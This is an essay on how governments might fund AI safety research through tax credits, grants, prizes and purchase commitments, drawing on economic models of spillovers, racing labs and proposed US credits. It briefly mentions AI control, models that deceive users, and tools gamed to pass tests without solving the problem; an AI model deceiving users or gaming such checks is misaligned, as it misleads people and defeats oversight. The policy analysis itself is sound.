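# Tax credits, grants, prizes and advance market commitments for AI safety research

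## Four ways to pay for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and resistant to misuse, and includes developing methods to test them. Private companies pay for much of it, but probably for less than the public needs. A government that wants more has four ways to pay. It can give firms a tax credit for the safety research they choose to do, award a grant to a project it has selected, offer a prize for a result, or promise to buy a product that nobody yet makes at scale.

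### What the research is and who does it

Some AI safety researchers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would make it hazardous, such as carrying out long tasks without human help. Others work on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that its developer does not trust, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal structure to work out how it reaches its answers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) traces all three fields to papers published since 2020. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a few years older, and companies have refined it extensively.

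Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do much of this research themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of what they can do. Nonprofits test models from outside the companies. One of them, METR, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and relies on companies for access to their models. University groups also do research, often on smaller or openly available models. Start-ups sell testing, auditing and, more recently, insurance against AI errors. Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds outside researchers.

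In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel argues for giving public money to the leading developers because they have the funds, the expertise and the closest access to the most advanced systems. (He writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has proposed a tax credit to Congress.) But companies with these advantages may also need the money least.

### Why the market supplies too little

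A firm that pays for research keeps only part of the value if others can copy the result. Economists call the rest a spillover. Safety research produces mostly ideas and algorithms, and Trout cites evidence that such assets spill over more often than others. Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to catch a model that deceives its users. Once the method is public, every rival can use it, but only the discoverer has paid for the years of failed attempts. Spillovers are the usual argument for public research grants. The argument is strongest for exploratory work, because a firm that tunes an established technique on its own product keeps more of the benefit.

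Spillovers can also occur within a single supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice, and competition generally drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier, by contrast, may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

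Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who neither made the system nor bought it. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) describes a market in which AI companies capture immense rewards from powerful systems while society bears the gravest risks: systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control. Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Trout finds that the technology giants among frontier developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that many of the start-ups plausibly could not. He still concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main problem, because competition and spillovers distort incentives at least as much. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance,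 though the company did not fund the research.) His conclusion seems harder to apply to the worst scenarios, where the harm would far exceed $20 billion.

Competition adds to the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites models in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful, and in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that each firm in these models decides only once, so the models cannot show how a developer behaves when a rival pulls ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this in a two-player race and found that falling behind drove unsafe development, although a laboratory game differs greatly from a company with a safety team, lawyers and a reputation.

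The best-known example from a company is OpenAI's. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on the control of future superhuman systems. Haykel recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and that one of the team's two leaders complained when he resigned that his group had been "struggling for compute". This is only one case, but it fits the theory well.

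Firms still have good reason to work on some safety problems. Trout gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Hallucinations annoy customers and keep AI out of high-stakes business, so whichever firm fixed them would gain a large advantage, and firms surely spend heavily on trying. Research on rare disasters brings no comparable reward. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety research, the total barely changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The wording of one question is weak evidence for this, though firms' incentives also support it. The case for public money is therefore strongest for exploratory work on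 rare and severe harms, and weakest for the reliability of products already on sale.

### How small the spending is

The most concrete recent figure comes from Anthropic, which published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) gives the safety share as about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. If the rest went to making models more capable, that work received about sixteen times as much compute as safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the imbalance across the industry higher, at "tens to hundreds of times".

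Both numbers are very uncertain. Anthropic's covers one company for one week and counts only chips, although much of the spending on safety research goes to salaries. Comparable figures for other companies are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research group, breaks down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but does not list safety separately. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, tried to count people instead, and roughly estimated that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, but the estimate comes from a newspaper column.

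More fundamentally, nobody has a clean definition of safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product. Counting safety work that also helps sales raises the share. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to draw the line for a different purpose, a limit on the compute that companies use to improve their models. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to treat doubtful cases as capability work. A firm claiming a tax credit for safety research would want to classify the same cases as safety work.

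A low share does not by itself prove that spending is too low, since some problems need little money. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but that is a judgement about priorities rather than a measurement of the right amount. The argument that the market undersupplies safety research is based on incentives, and the spending figures are only consistent with it.

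### The four instruments

A research tax credit lets a firm subtract a percentage of its qualifying research spending from the tax it owes. At a rate of 25%, a firm that spends $40 million on qualifying work owes $10 million less in tax and bears the other $30 million itself. If the credit is refundable, the government pays cash when the credit exceeds the tax owed. An appropriated grant is money that a legislature approves and an agency awards in advance to a selected project. An inducement prize is a reward, announced beforehand, for the first or best result that meets stated criteria. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist at scale, or to top up the price that other buyers pay for it, provided the product meets a specification.

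| Instrument | Who chooses the work? | When does the government pay? | Who loses if the work fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The firm, within a legal definition of qualifying research | After the firm has spent the money, usually through its tax return | The firm and the taxpayer, in proportions that the credit rate sets |
| Appropriated grant | The agency, from the proposals it receives | Before the work, or in instalments | Mostly the taxpayer |
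| Inducement prize | The government sets the goal; entrants choose the method | After an entrant meets the criteria | The entrants |
| Advance market commitment | The government writes the specification; firms choose how to meet it | On delivery, unit by unit | The firms that tried to supply it |

Prizes and AMCs both pay only for success, but a prize pays once for a result, even if nobody goes on to use it. An AMC pays for each unit supplied, so the firm earns nothing until it has a working product and somebody to use it. In AI safety, a prize could reward a team that demonstrates a new monitoring tool, while an AMC could pay for several hundred organisations to run it.

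Economists group grants and tax credits as push funding, which pays for work before there are results, and prizes and AMCs as pull funding, which pays for results on delivery. A tax credit counts as push funding even though the money arrives after the firm has spent its own, because the firm receives it whether or not the research worked. Pull funding spares taxpayers the cost of failures, but researchers must find the money to get started, which a frontier developer can do easily and a four-person nonprofit usually cannot.

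*Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2013) compares patents, grants, prizes and tax credits by asking who holds the relevant information and who lacks capital. It suggests that grants may work best where the government can evaluate projects better than others can. Tax credits may work best where innovators know things about their projects that outsiders do not, and have trouble raising money. Frontier developers know far more about their own models than any official does, but investors have been eager to fund them, so they fit the first condition for tax credits much better than the second.

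### Three tests

Targeting is the extent to which the money goes to the work the public most needs. A tax credit for anything a firm can label safety research would subsidize work on reducing hallucinations on the same terms as research on loss of control, even though firms already have strong reasons to reduce hallucinations.

An instrument's information demands are what a government must know to use it well. For example, to offer a prize for detecting deception in AI models, officials would have to specify in advance a test that a real detector passes but a method tuned to the test fails.

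Capture happens when a programme's rules or awards shift to favour the interests of those it pays. An agency that has to define which safety research qualifies for a tax credit will need expert advice, and many of the experts work for the companies that would claim the credit.

The tests can conflict. A narrow definition improves targeting but takes more knowledge to write, and officials who lack that knowledge will probably rely on the industry for it.

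### Evidence from other fields

Public funding of AI safety research is too recent to have produced much evidence on which instrument works. Public funding of research in medicine, energy and defence has a longer record, and each field shares part of AI safety's funding problem. A vaccine protects people who never took it, just as a safety technique can protect people who never use the AI model. Clean energy prevents harm to third parties. Defence technology often has no customer other than the government.

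The comparison is weakest on measuring success. Vaccine researchers can count infections in two groups of patients. Safety researchers have no agreed equivalent, and for the worst risks they cannot get one by waiting to see what happens, because a long run without a catastrophe is little evidence that the precautions worked. This matters most for prizes and AMCs, whose funders must define success before anyone starts work.

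There are also few buyers. A health programme may buy a vaccine for millions of people, whereas a tool for controlling the most advanced models has perhaps a dozen possible users, most of which compete directly with each other and could build their own. A promise to buy a large quantity makes little sense for such a tool. It makes more sense for products that many organisations could use, such as independent tests of AI systems before a hospital or bank adopts them.

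AI also changes faster than most of the technologies these instruments have supported. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to figures Gan takes from the company's accounts. At that pace, if a grant programme took a year to go from call for proposals to first payment, it would fund work on systems trained with a quarter of the compute budget available when the money arrived. An AMC's specification would become even more outdated, because it has to stay fixed for years if firms are to trust it.

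## Economic models of when each instrument works

Economists have mainly treated the choice of instrument as depending on what the government and researchers each know. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts, in which the government pays chosen teams to do the work. If the government knows as much as the researchers about an invention's value, cost and chance of success, a contract works best because officials can hire the right number of teams. A patent creates a temporary monopoly, so some people who would have bought the invention at cost go without it. A prize avoids the monopoly but may attract too many teams, all paying to do the same work. These defects are worth accepting when researchers know more than the government. More valuable inventions earn more under a patent, so officials don't have to estimate their value.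 With a prize, researchers decide whether to enter based on what they know about their own costs and odds.

*Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to this literature, concludes that public rewards work best for inventions that are easy to define and very valuable to society. Safety research is often very valuable to society but hard to define. Patents also suit it badly, because a patent makes money by keeping rivals from freely using a technique that the public wants every developer to use.

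Hemel and Ouellette added tax credits to the comparison. They start from the idea that the instruments would all cost society the same if the government could tailor each one perfectly. Ouellette (2014), in *Innovation Law Beyond IP*, gives an example in which a project has a one-in-ten chance of success and the researcher's expected return falls $1 short of the cost. The government can close the gap with a $1 grant, a $1 tax credit or a $10 prize, since a one-in-ten chance of $10 is worth $1 on average. This equivalence holds only for researchers who care about money and do not mind risk, and it ignores administrative costs and the harm from monopoly pricing.

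The choice therefore depends on how reality differs from the example. One difference is the private information that favours tax credits over grants. Another is that researchers may lack capital or fear losses, in which case $1 today may be a stronger incentive than a one-in-ten chance of $10 later. Ouellette also considers who pays for each instrument. Users of a patented product pay for the patent through its price, while all taxpayers normally pay for grants, credits and prizes. A levy on AI companies could shift the cost of safety research towards the people who use AI.

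Delmotte (2020), in *The Case Against Tax Subsidies in Innovation Policy*, objects that scholars in this field often presume perfect information and benevolent policymakers. The first objection seems unfair to Hemel and Ouellette, whose main argument for tax credits is that officials lack information. But their framework does assume that officials want to choose the best instrument, so it leaves out capture by interest groups.

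### Two projects and a government that cannot tell them apart

Suppose two safety projects cost 10 each, say in millions of dollars. The good project succeeds with probability 0.6 and the long shot with probability 0.1, but only the firm knows these odds. A success is worth 8 to the firm and 50 to the public, including the firm. The good project's expected value to the public is 0.6 × 50 = 30, three times its cost. The long shot's is 0.1 × 50 = 5, half its cost, so the government would prefer that the firm not pursue it.

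Without help, no firm does either project. The good project earns the firm 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, which is 5.2 less than it costs. A 52% tax credit covers that 5.2, so the firm breaks even. The long shot earns only 0.8 on average, so the firm turns it down because it would still have to pay 4.8 after the credit.

A prize of 8.67 has the same effect. A winner collects 8.67 from the government and 8 from the market, or 16.67 in all. A 60% chance of 16.67 is worth 10. A 10% chance is worth only 1.67, so the long shot is still unprofitable. The government expects to pay 0.6 × 8.67 = 5.2, the same as with the credit.

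A grant for the full cost attracts both projects, because the applicants have nothing to lose. If officials pick one at random, it succeeds 35% of the time, the average of 60% and 10%. If reviewers pick the better project four times in five, the success rate rises to 50% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). That is still below the 60% that the credit and the prize achieve without reviewers, and the grant costs the government 10. Experiments can measure how often real reviewers pick the better project. A grant of only 5.2, with the firm paying the rest, would sort the projects as well as the credit does. Both sort projects by making firms risk their own money, which a government can do without using the tax system.

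The credit doesn't have to be exactly 52%, a figure an official could calculate only by knowing the odds. Any credit from 52% up to 92% attracts only the good project, as does any prize from 8.67 up to 92.

Mistakes are more expensive with the prize, however. A government that knew only the value of a success might offer 42, which together with the firm's own 8 would give the winner the full public value of 50. Firms would then weigh costs and odds as the public would, but the expected payout would rise from 5.2 to 25.2. The offer could also attract too many entrants, which is the overcrowding in Wright's analysis. Suppose several firms have projects like the good one, each succeeds or fails independently, and the successful firms draw lots for the whole reward. Two teams would be best for the public, because a third costs 10 and adds only about 10 percentage points to the chance of at least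 one success, which is worth 4.8. But four would enter, because each could expect about 12 back for the 10 it spends.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The table compares the government's expected cost of getting the good project done through a credit or a prize with the cost of one full grant, which may go to the wrong project. The credit and the prize cost the same only under the example's convenient assumptions.

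| Assumption | Tax credit | Prize | Full grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| The firm also claims the credit on 100 of spending it had already planned | 57.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Investors want 1.5 back, on average, for every 1 they put at risk | 6.8 | 10.2 | 10 |

A credit of 52% on 110 of spending costs the government 57.2, and 52 of that buys no new research. The firm's owners keep the 52, so it is not lost to the economy, but the government must raise it through taxes, which discourage some useful activity. If each 1 of tax revenue costs the economy an extra 0.35, raising the 57.2 cancels the good project's net gain of 20. A credit that paid only for increases in spending would solve the problem if the tax authority knew what the firm would have spent anyway, but the firm has little reason to tell it. Frontier developers already have safety teams, so a credit for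 safety research would cover a lot of spending they had already planned.

The bottom row of the table describes a researcher with no cash. With a prize, investors must put up the whole 10 and want 15 back on average, which raises the prize to 17 and the expected payout to 10.2. With a credit, they risk only the part that the government does not cover. They will risk 3.2 for an expected return of 4.8, so the credit must rise to 6.8. This assumes that the researcher receives the credit quickly or can borrow cheaply against it, and gets it in cash even if no tax is due. Only the grant works for a small nonprofit that cannot find investors.

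Failures can also be valuable. *The Case for Tax* (2013), a note in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that tax credits, unlike patents, reward unsuccessful research. Suppose that learning why a safety method fails is worth 10 to the public. The long shot is then worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, more than it costs, so the government should want both projects. The long shot does not go ahead under either the 52% credit or the 8.67 prize. It does with a grant of the full cost, and the reviewers' mistakes matter less because neither project wastes money. This seems a realistic case for exploratory safety research, where showing convincingly that a popular method does not work can save other teams years.

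Finally, suppose that nobody can reliably verify success. The credit and the grant still work, because they pay for the attempt, but a prize depends on its test. If a firm can spend 2 on a method that passes the test without solving the problem, a prize of 8.67 gives it a profit of 6.67, while a firm that honestly tries to solve the problem only breaks even. If the criteria are vague, the government may instead deny a real success to save money, and firms that expect this will not enter.

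Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, build a guide for policymakers around such limits. They ask whether officials can describe the problem, specify a solution that someone could verify, and identify capable teams in advance. AI safety is their example of a problem that officials can describe without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. For such problems, their framework rules out AMCs and prizes for hitting a fixed target. If officials can identify good teams, it favours research contracts and programmes run by expert managers who are free to change direction. If they cannot, it leaves tax credits, efforts to train and build up the field, and prizes for the best entry, which require judges to compare entries but not to define success.

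The framework is less consistent about ordinary project grants. Its text says that describing the problem precisely makes them possible, but its table lists them only where officials can also specify the solution. The text is more convincing, because governments routinely fund projects without knowing what the solution will be.

Clancy and colleagues also show that the success of guaranteed demand depends heavily on the state of the technology. A 2007 American law required fuel suppliers to blend growing amounts of biofuel into their fuel. Corn ethanol, made by a mature process, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol made from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut its targets.

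Only some AI safety problems can be specified in advance. No one can write a specification for a model that will never deceive its users, but an agency could hide a hundred known flaws in a set of models and pay for a tool that finds ninety-five of them. However, the planted flaws may differ from those that arise in training.

### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when a funder can measure only part of the work. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and spoken language and drill the skills on the test instead.

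Suppose a researcher spends effort *a* on work that the funder can measure and effort *b* on work that it cannot. The researcher receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of *a*, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total, *a* + *b*. Moving an hour from *b* to *a* then raises the researcher's pay without making the work more tiring, so any bonus, however small, reduces *b* to zero. Without a bonus, the researcher still does as much work as he or she is willing to do for its own sake, and has no reason not to divide it as the funder prefers. If the measured work is useless without the rest, the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the funder has a good measure of *a* and researchers respond strongly to money.

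The extreme result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a funder should pay less for measured performance when the competing tasks are harder to measure. As a remedy, they suggest separating the tasks, with some workers doing the easily measured ones under strong incentives and others doing the rest.

In safety research, a prize for finding planted flaws rewards teams for studying those flaws, which may draw them away from understanding how real ones arise. A grant is closer to a fixed wage. To apply the remedy, a government might offer prizes or purchase commitments for testing tools and grants for exploratory work, preferably to different teams. A tax credit also has a multitask problem. It pays for expenses that a company can document, but the public also cares about the quality of the research and whether the company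 delays a release when the results are worrying.

### When the firms are racing

So far the firm has chosen only whether to do a safety project. A frontier developer also chooses how fast to develop more capable models, and a subsidy can affect that choice too.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which wipes out the winner's reward and harms them all. Two equations describe what compute buys:

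- performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β
- safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 is a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while α and β set how quickly safety and performance rise with compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

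If compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on both uses, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% if θ is 2. For identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety only when θ is below α/β. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real systems, so we cannot tell from the model whether cheaper compute would help or harm.

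A very large subsidy to a single developer makes the race safe, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety. Subsidising the developer that is more worried about safety does not reliably help either. This is better than subsidising its rival if the worried developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only somewhat, it often makes things worse, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

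These results come from solving the model numerically at many parameter values and are not general proofs. They also concern compute that a developer can use for any purpose, whereas a tax credit can be restricted to safety research. But a company that had already planned that research can spend the money from the credit on anything, just as it can spend the savings from cheaper compute.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also let firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and vary the number of firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push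 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number of firms, it raises that risk. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This counts against a tax credit open to every developer, which would support firms without limiting their number.

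*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, even a very large risk of it does nothing to slow the race. The risk enters every competitor's calculations in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy. This result depends on treating the risk as fully shared. In models where a developer's own speed adds to the danger, the developer has at least some reason to hold back.

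### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

Of these models, Tsoy's is the closest to an ordinary policy comparison. It describes a company that supplies a language model to competing firms. A subsidy raises safety investment and profits but costs public money. Audits and fines raise safety at a lower public cost, but they reduce profits, so strict rules may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The comparison assumes that auditors enforce the rules perfectly, and the whole model leaves out catastrophic risks.

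Tsoy's equations also show how a subsidy can fail to improve safety. Each customer firm aims for a certain total amount of safety training and provides whatever the supplier does not. Suppose the target is 100 units, of which the supplier provides 30 and the customer 70. If a subsidy persuades the supplier to provide 50, the customer cuts its own contribution to 50, and the chatbot is as safe as before. The government would do better to subsidise the customer, which would then raise its target. A subsidy to the supplier improves safety only if it is large enough for the supplier to exceed the customers' target on its own.

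This kind of displacement is likely wherever companies know how much safety they want and can buy it. It is less likely for research on catastrophic risks, where a business that uses a chatbot has no target level of safety and could not reach it if it had one.

### A subsidy for safety and a limit on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents the model that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. In it, three labs each divide their compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). They race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With this split, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, and a slower race gives that knowledge more time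 to accumulate.

Each of the three labs bears only a third of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole gain in its chance of commercial leadership. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least 8.3 percentage points. If the labs decided together, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

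If the government in this model makes every lab put 25% of its compute into safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs limit the drop by racing harder, raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common limit on speed, the same safety share brings the risk down to 4.1%. The speed limit accounts for almost all of the difference, since the risk under it is 5.8% even if safety research stays at 5%.

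Two features of the model exaggerate this contrast. First, labs that put 25% of compute into safety and 75% into capability research have none left for customers. Labs in the model accept this because they earn nothing from customers during the race, but a real company would lose its revenue. Second, the speed limit is drastic, cutting capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthening the race from 18 months to 69. If the common limit can delay the finish by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%, not far below the risk with the higher safety share alone.

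In a companion paper, Gan studies a single regulated lab whose extra safety compute comes from compute that would have served customers, while capability research keeps its pace. Customers lose about 11.5% of the value of their services over the period, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%. This reduction is slightly larger than the racing labs achieve, and customers lose far less. Part of the gain comes from timing rather than the absence of racing, because the lab uses more of its safety compute early, when it is most effective.

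All these figures are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the strength of the competition is set so that the labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. A common limit on speed reduces a starting risk of 25% to 3.8%. With a starting risk below about 12%, or a race shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot explain why labs would race at the assumed speed. The labs' tendency to speed up as safety improves is more robust, because it follows from their incentives across most of the cases the paper tests.

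### What a safety subsidy can do about the race

None of the four instruments, in its usual form, limits how fast a developer may advance its AI. Neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits.

The instruments differ in who receives the money. A tax credit goes to the competing AI developers, and a developer that had already planned its safety research could spend the whole credit on capability research. A grant to a university or an independent nonprofit avoids this, and so does a prize that an outside team wins.

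Even when outsiders are paid to do safety research, developers can respond to their discoveries by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case in which safety research becomes 25% more productive, as it might after a good discovery. If the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%, but they speed up and it settles at 66%. Across the cases with more productive research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains, so a subsidy can still be worth its cost, but an estimate that ignores the labs' response will be too high.

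A government could also attach a speed limit to the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, and a tax credit could carry a similar condition. The condition would achieve little unless it applied to every lab. In Gan's model of three labs, if just one slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%.

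## Tax credits and appropriated grants in law and in the budget

Two plans for an AI safety research credit have been proposed in the United States. The first came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Haykel writes for, in a two-page memo of March 2025, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer could claim 25% of its qualifying research spending if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings and maintained a public safety framework. The framework would explain how the company assesses risks and responds to incidents. In Haykel's longer version, it would also commit the company to specific actions if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult technical agencies. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and require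 Congress to review it.

Eight areas of research would qualify: alignment, security, robustness, transparency, governance, privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. The list is poorly targeted because customers already pay for some of these improvements, such as assistants that are easier to work with.

The second plan, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published in the *SMU Law Review* in 2026, combines a credit for safety research with tax breaks for buyers of secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The research credit is modeled on the orphan drug credit. Drug firms can claim 25% of the cost of the clinical tests that regulators require for drugs against rare diseases, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*. Arbel notes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that hundreds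 of these drugs won approval in the decades after Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983. But the act also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit was not the only cause.

The orphan drug credit is also easier to administer than a safety credit would be. The drug regulator decides which diseases count as rare and which tests a drug needs, so the IRS mostly has to check costs. No agency makes comparable decisions for AI safety. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the plan, reports that it would start with broad categories of spending that auditors can verify, such as alignment research, interpretability and staff training, and that officials would refine them as the field matured.

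The tax break for buyers raises the same problem, because somebody has to certify the products. Arbel imagines a 10% credit on certified AI services and concedes that a full set of criteria may not exist yet. He expects the credit to influence foreign developers too, since they would want certification to sell in America. The credit's cost would grow with the market for AI rather than with the amount of safety research. If businesses bought $50 billion of certified services a year, the credit would cost $5 billion, even if they all would have been just as safe without it.

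The 2025 draft included escalating tax penalties, according to its abstract on TaxProf Blog (*Eyal & Arbel*, 2025). The abstract of the published article mentions only the recapture of tax benefits. It is easier to win political support for recapture alone, but it is much weaker, because a developer that has claimed $10 million can lose only $10 million, however much harm it causes.

Neither plan seems to have become law by December 2026, and any bill based on them has attracted little notice. ARI tried to get its credit into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Axios thought Republicans would accept a financial incentive more readily than regulation. The bill became law that July, but the Treasury's list of tax breaks in force at the end of the month includes no credit for AI safety. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted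 that a related idea, a tax break for companies whose models pass an independent security audit, was also still only a proposal.

### What the credit would be worth

Haykel illustrates ARI's plan with a fictional developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He calls a quarter of that spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. Exempting $10 million of income from tax saves the company much less than subtracting $10 million from its tax bill, as the table shows for the federal corporate tax rate of 21%.

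| Rule | Matrix's tax bill | Saving | Saving as a share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210 million | – | – |
| $10 million of income is exempt | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |
| $10 million credit | $200 million | $10 million | 25% |
| $10 million credit, with a matching cut in deductions | $202.1 million | $7.9 million | 19.75% |

ARI presumably means a true credit, since both documents refer to a 25% tax credit. The last row applies a rule from the existing federal research credit. Firms deduct research costs from taxable income, and a firm that claims the credit must reduce its deductions by the amount of the credit. Congress would have to decide whether to apply the same rule to safety research.

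The larger problem is the condition that spending must rise. Haykel says it makes the credit an incentive for new research rather than a subsidy for existing research, but in his example the 25% applies to the whole $40 million, not just the increase. If Matrix spent $39 million last year and spends $39 million again, it gets nothing. If it spends $40 million, it gets $10 million, so it ends up $9 million better off even if the extra research is useless. The company could also alternate between $38 million and $40 million, collecting $10 million every second year while its average spending stays at $39 million.

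If the credit covered only the increase, the extra $1 million would earn $250,000. That would cost the government far less, but this design also has a flaw, which Congress discovered with the original research credit. The 1981 credit, described in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), was also 25% and applied to spending above a firm's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research therefore raised that average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. A growing firm gained 25 cents at first and then lost about 8 cents a year for three years, so its only real benefit was getting the money earlier.

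Congress changed the formula in 1989, and most claims today use a later version that still excludes a base amount. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the average subsidy for an extra dollar of research is 8.2 cents, and concludes that the credit targets extra research no better than a flat credit on all research would. A safety credit would probably target extra research even less well, because frontier developers are growing fast. Anthropic's safety budget, for example, will exceed the previous year's level without a credit if it grows even a fraction as fast as the company's spending on compute.

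The Congressional Research Service estimates how large a flat credit must be for firms to do the amount of research that is best for society. The rate is 14% if research returns twice as much to society as to the firm, 21% if it returns four times as much, and 26.6% if it returns twenty times as much. By this measure, a 25% credit is reasonable for research worth well over four times as much to the public as to the firm. That ratio is plausible for work on rare disasters but not for most work on data privacy.

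AI developers can claim the existing credit for some safety research. It covers salaries and rented computer time for technical research aimed at a new or improved product or process. It excludes equipment that a firm buys and research in the social sciences, which probably rules out much research on AI governance. Technical research on safety and on capabilities qualifies on the same terms, so the credit gives a firm no reason to favour safety.

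### Spending through the tax code

Stanley Surrey, a Harvard law professor who ran tax policy at the Treasury in the 1960s, argued that a special tax break is really a spending programme. He proposed imagining the same policy as direct spending and asking whether Congress would still vote for it. As direct spending, ARI's credit would be a programme with no budget limit that pays each developer a quarter of whatever it spends on eight broad topics. Nobody would compare one project with another before paying. Congress would probably ask harder questions about such a programme than about a credit.

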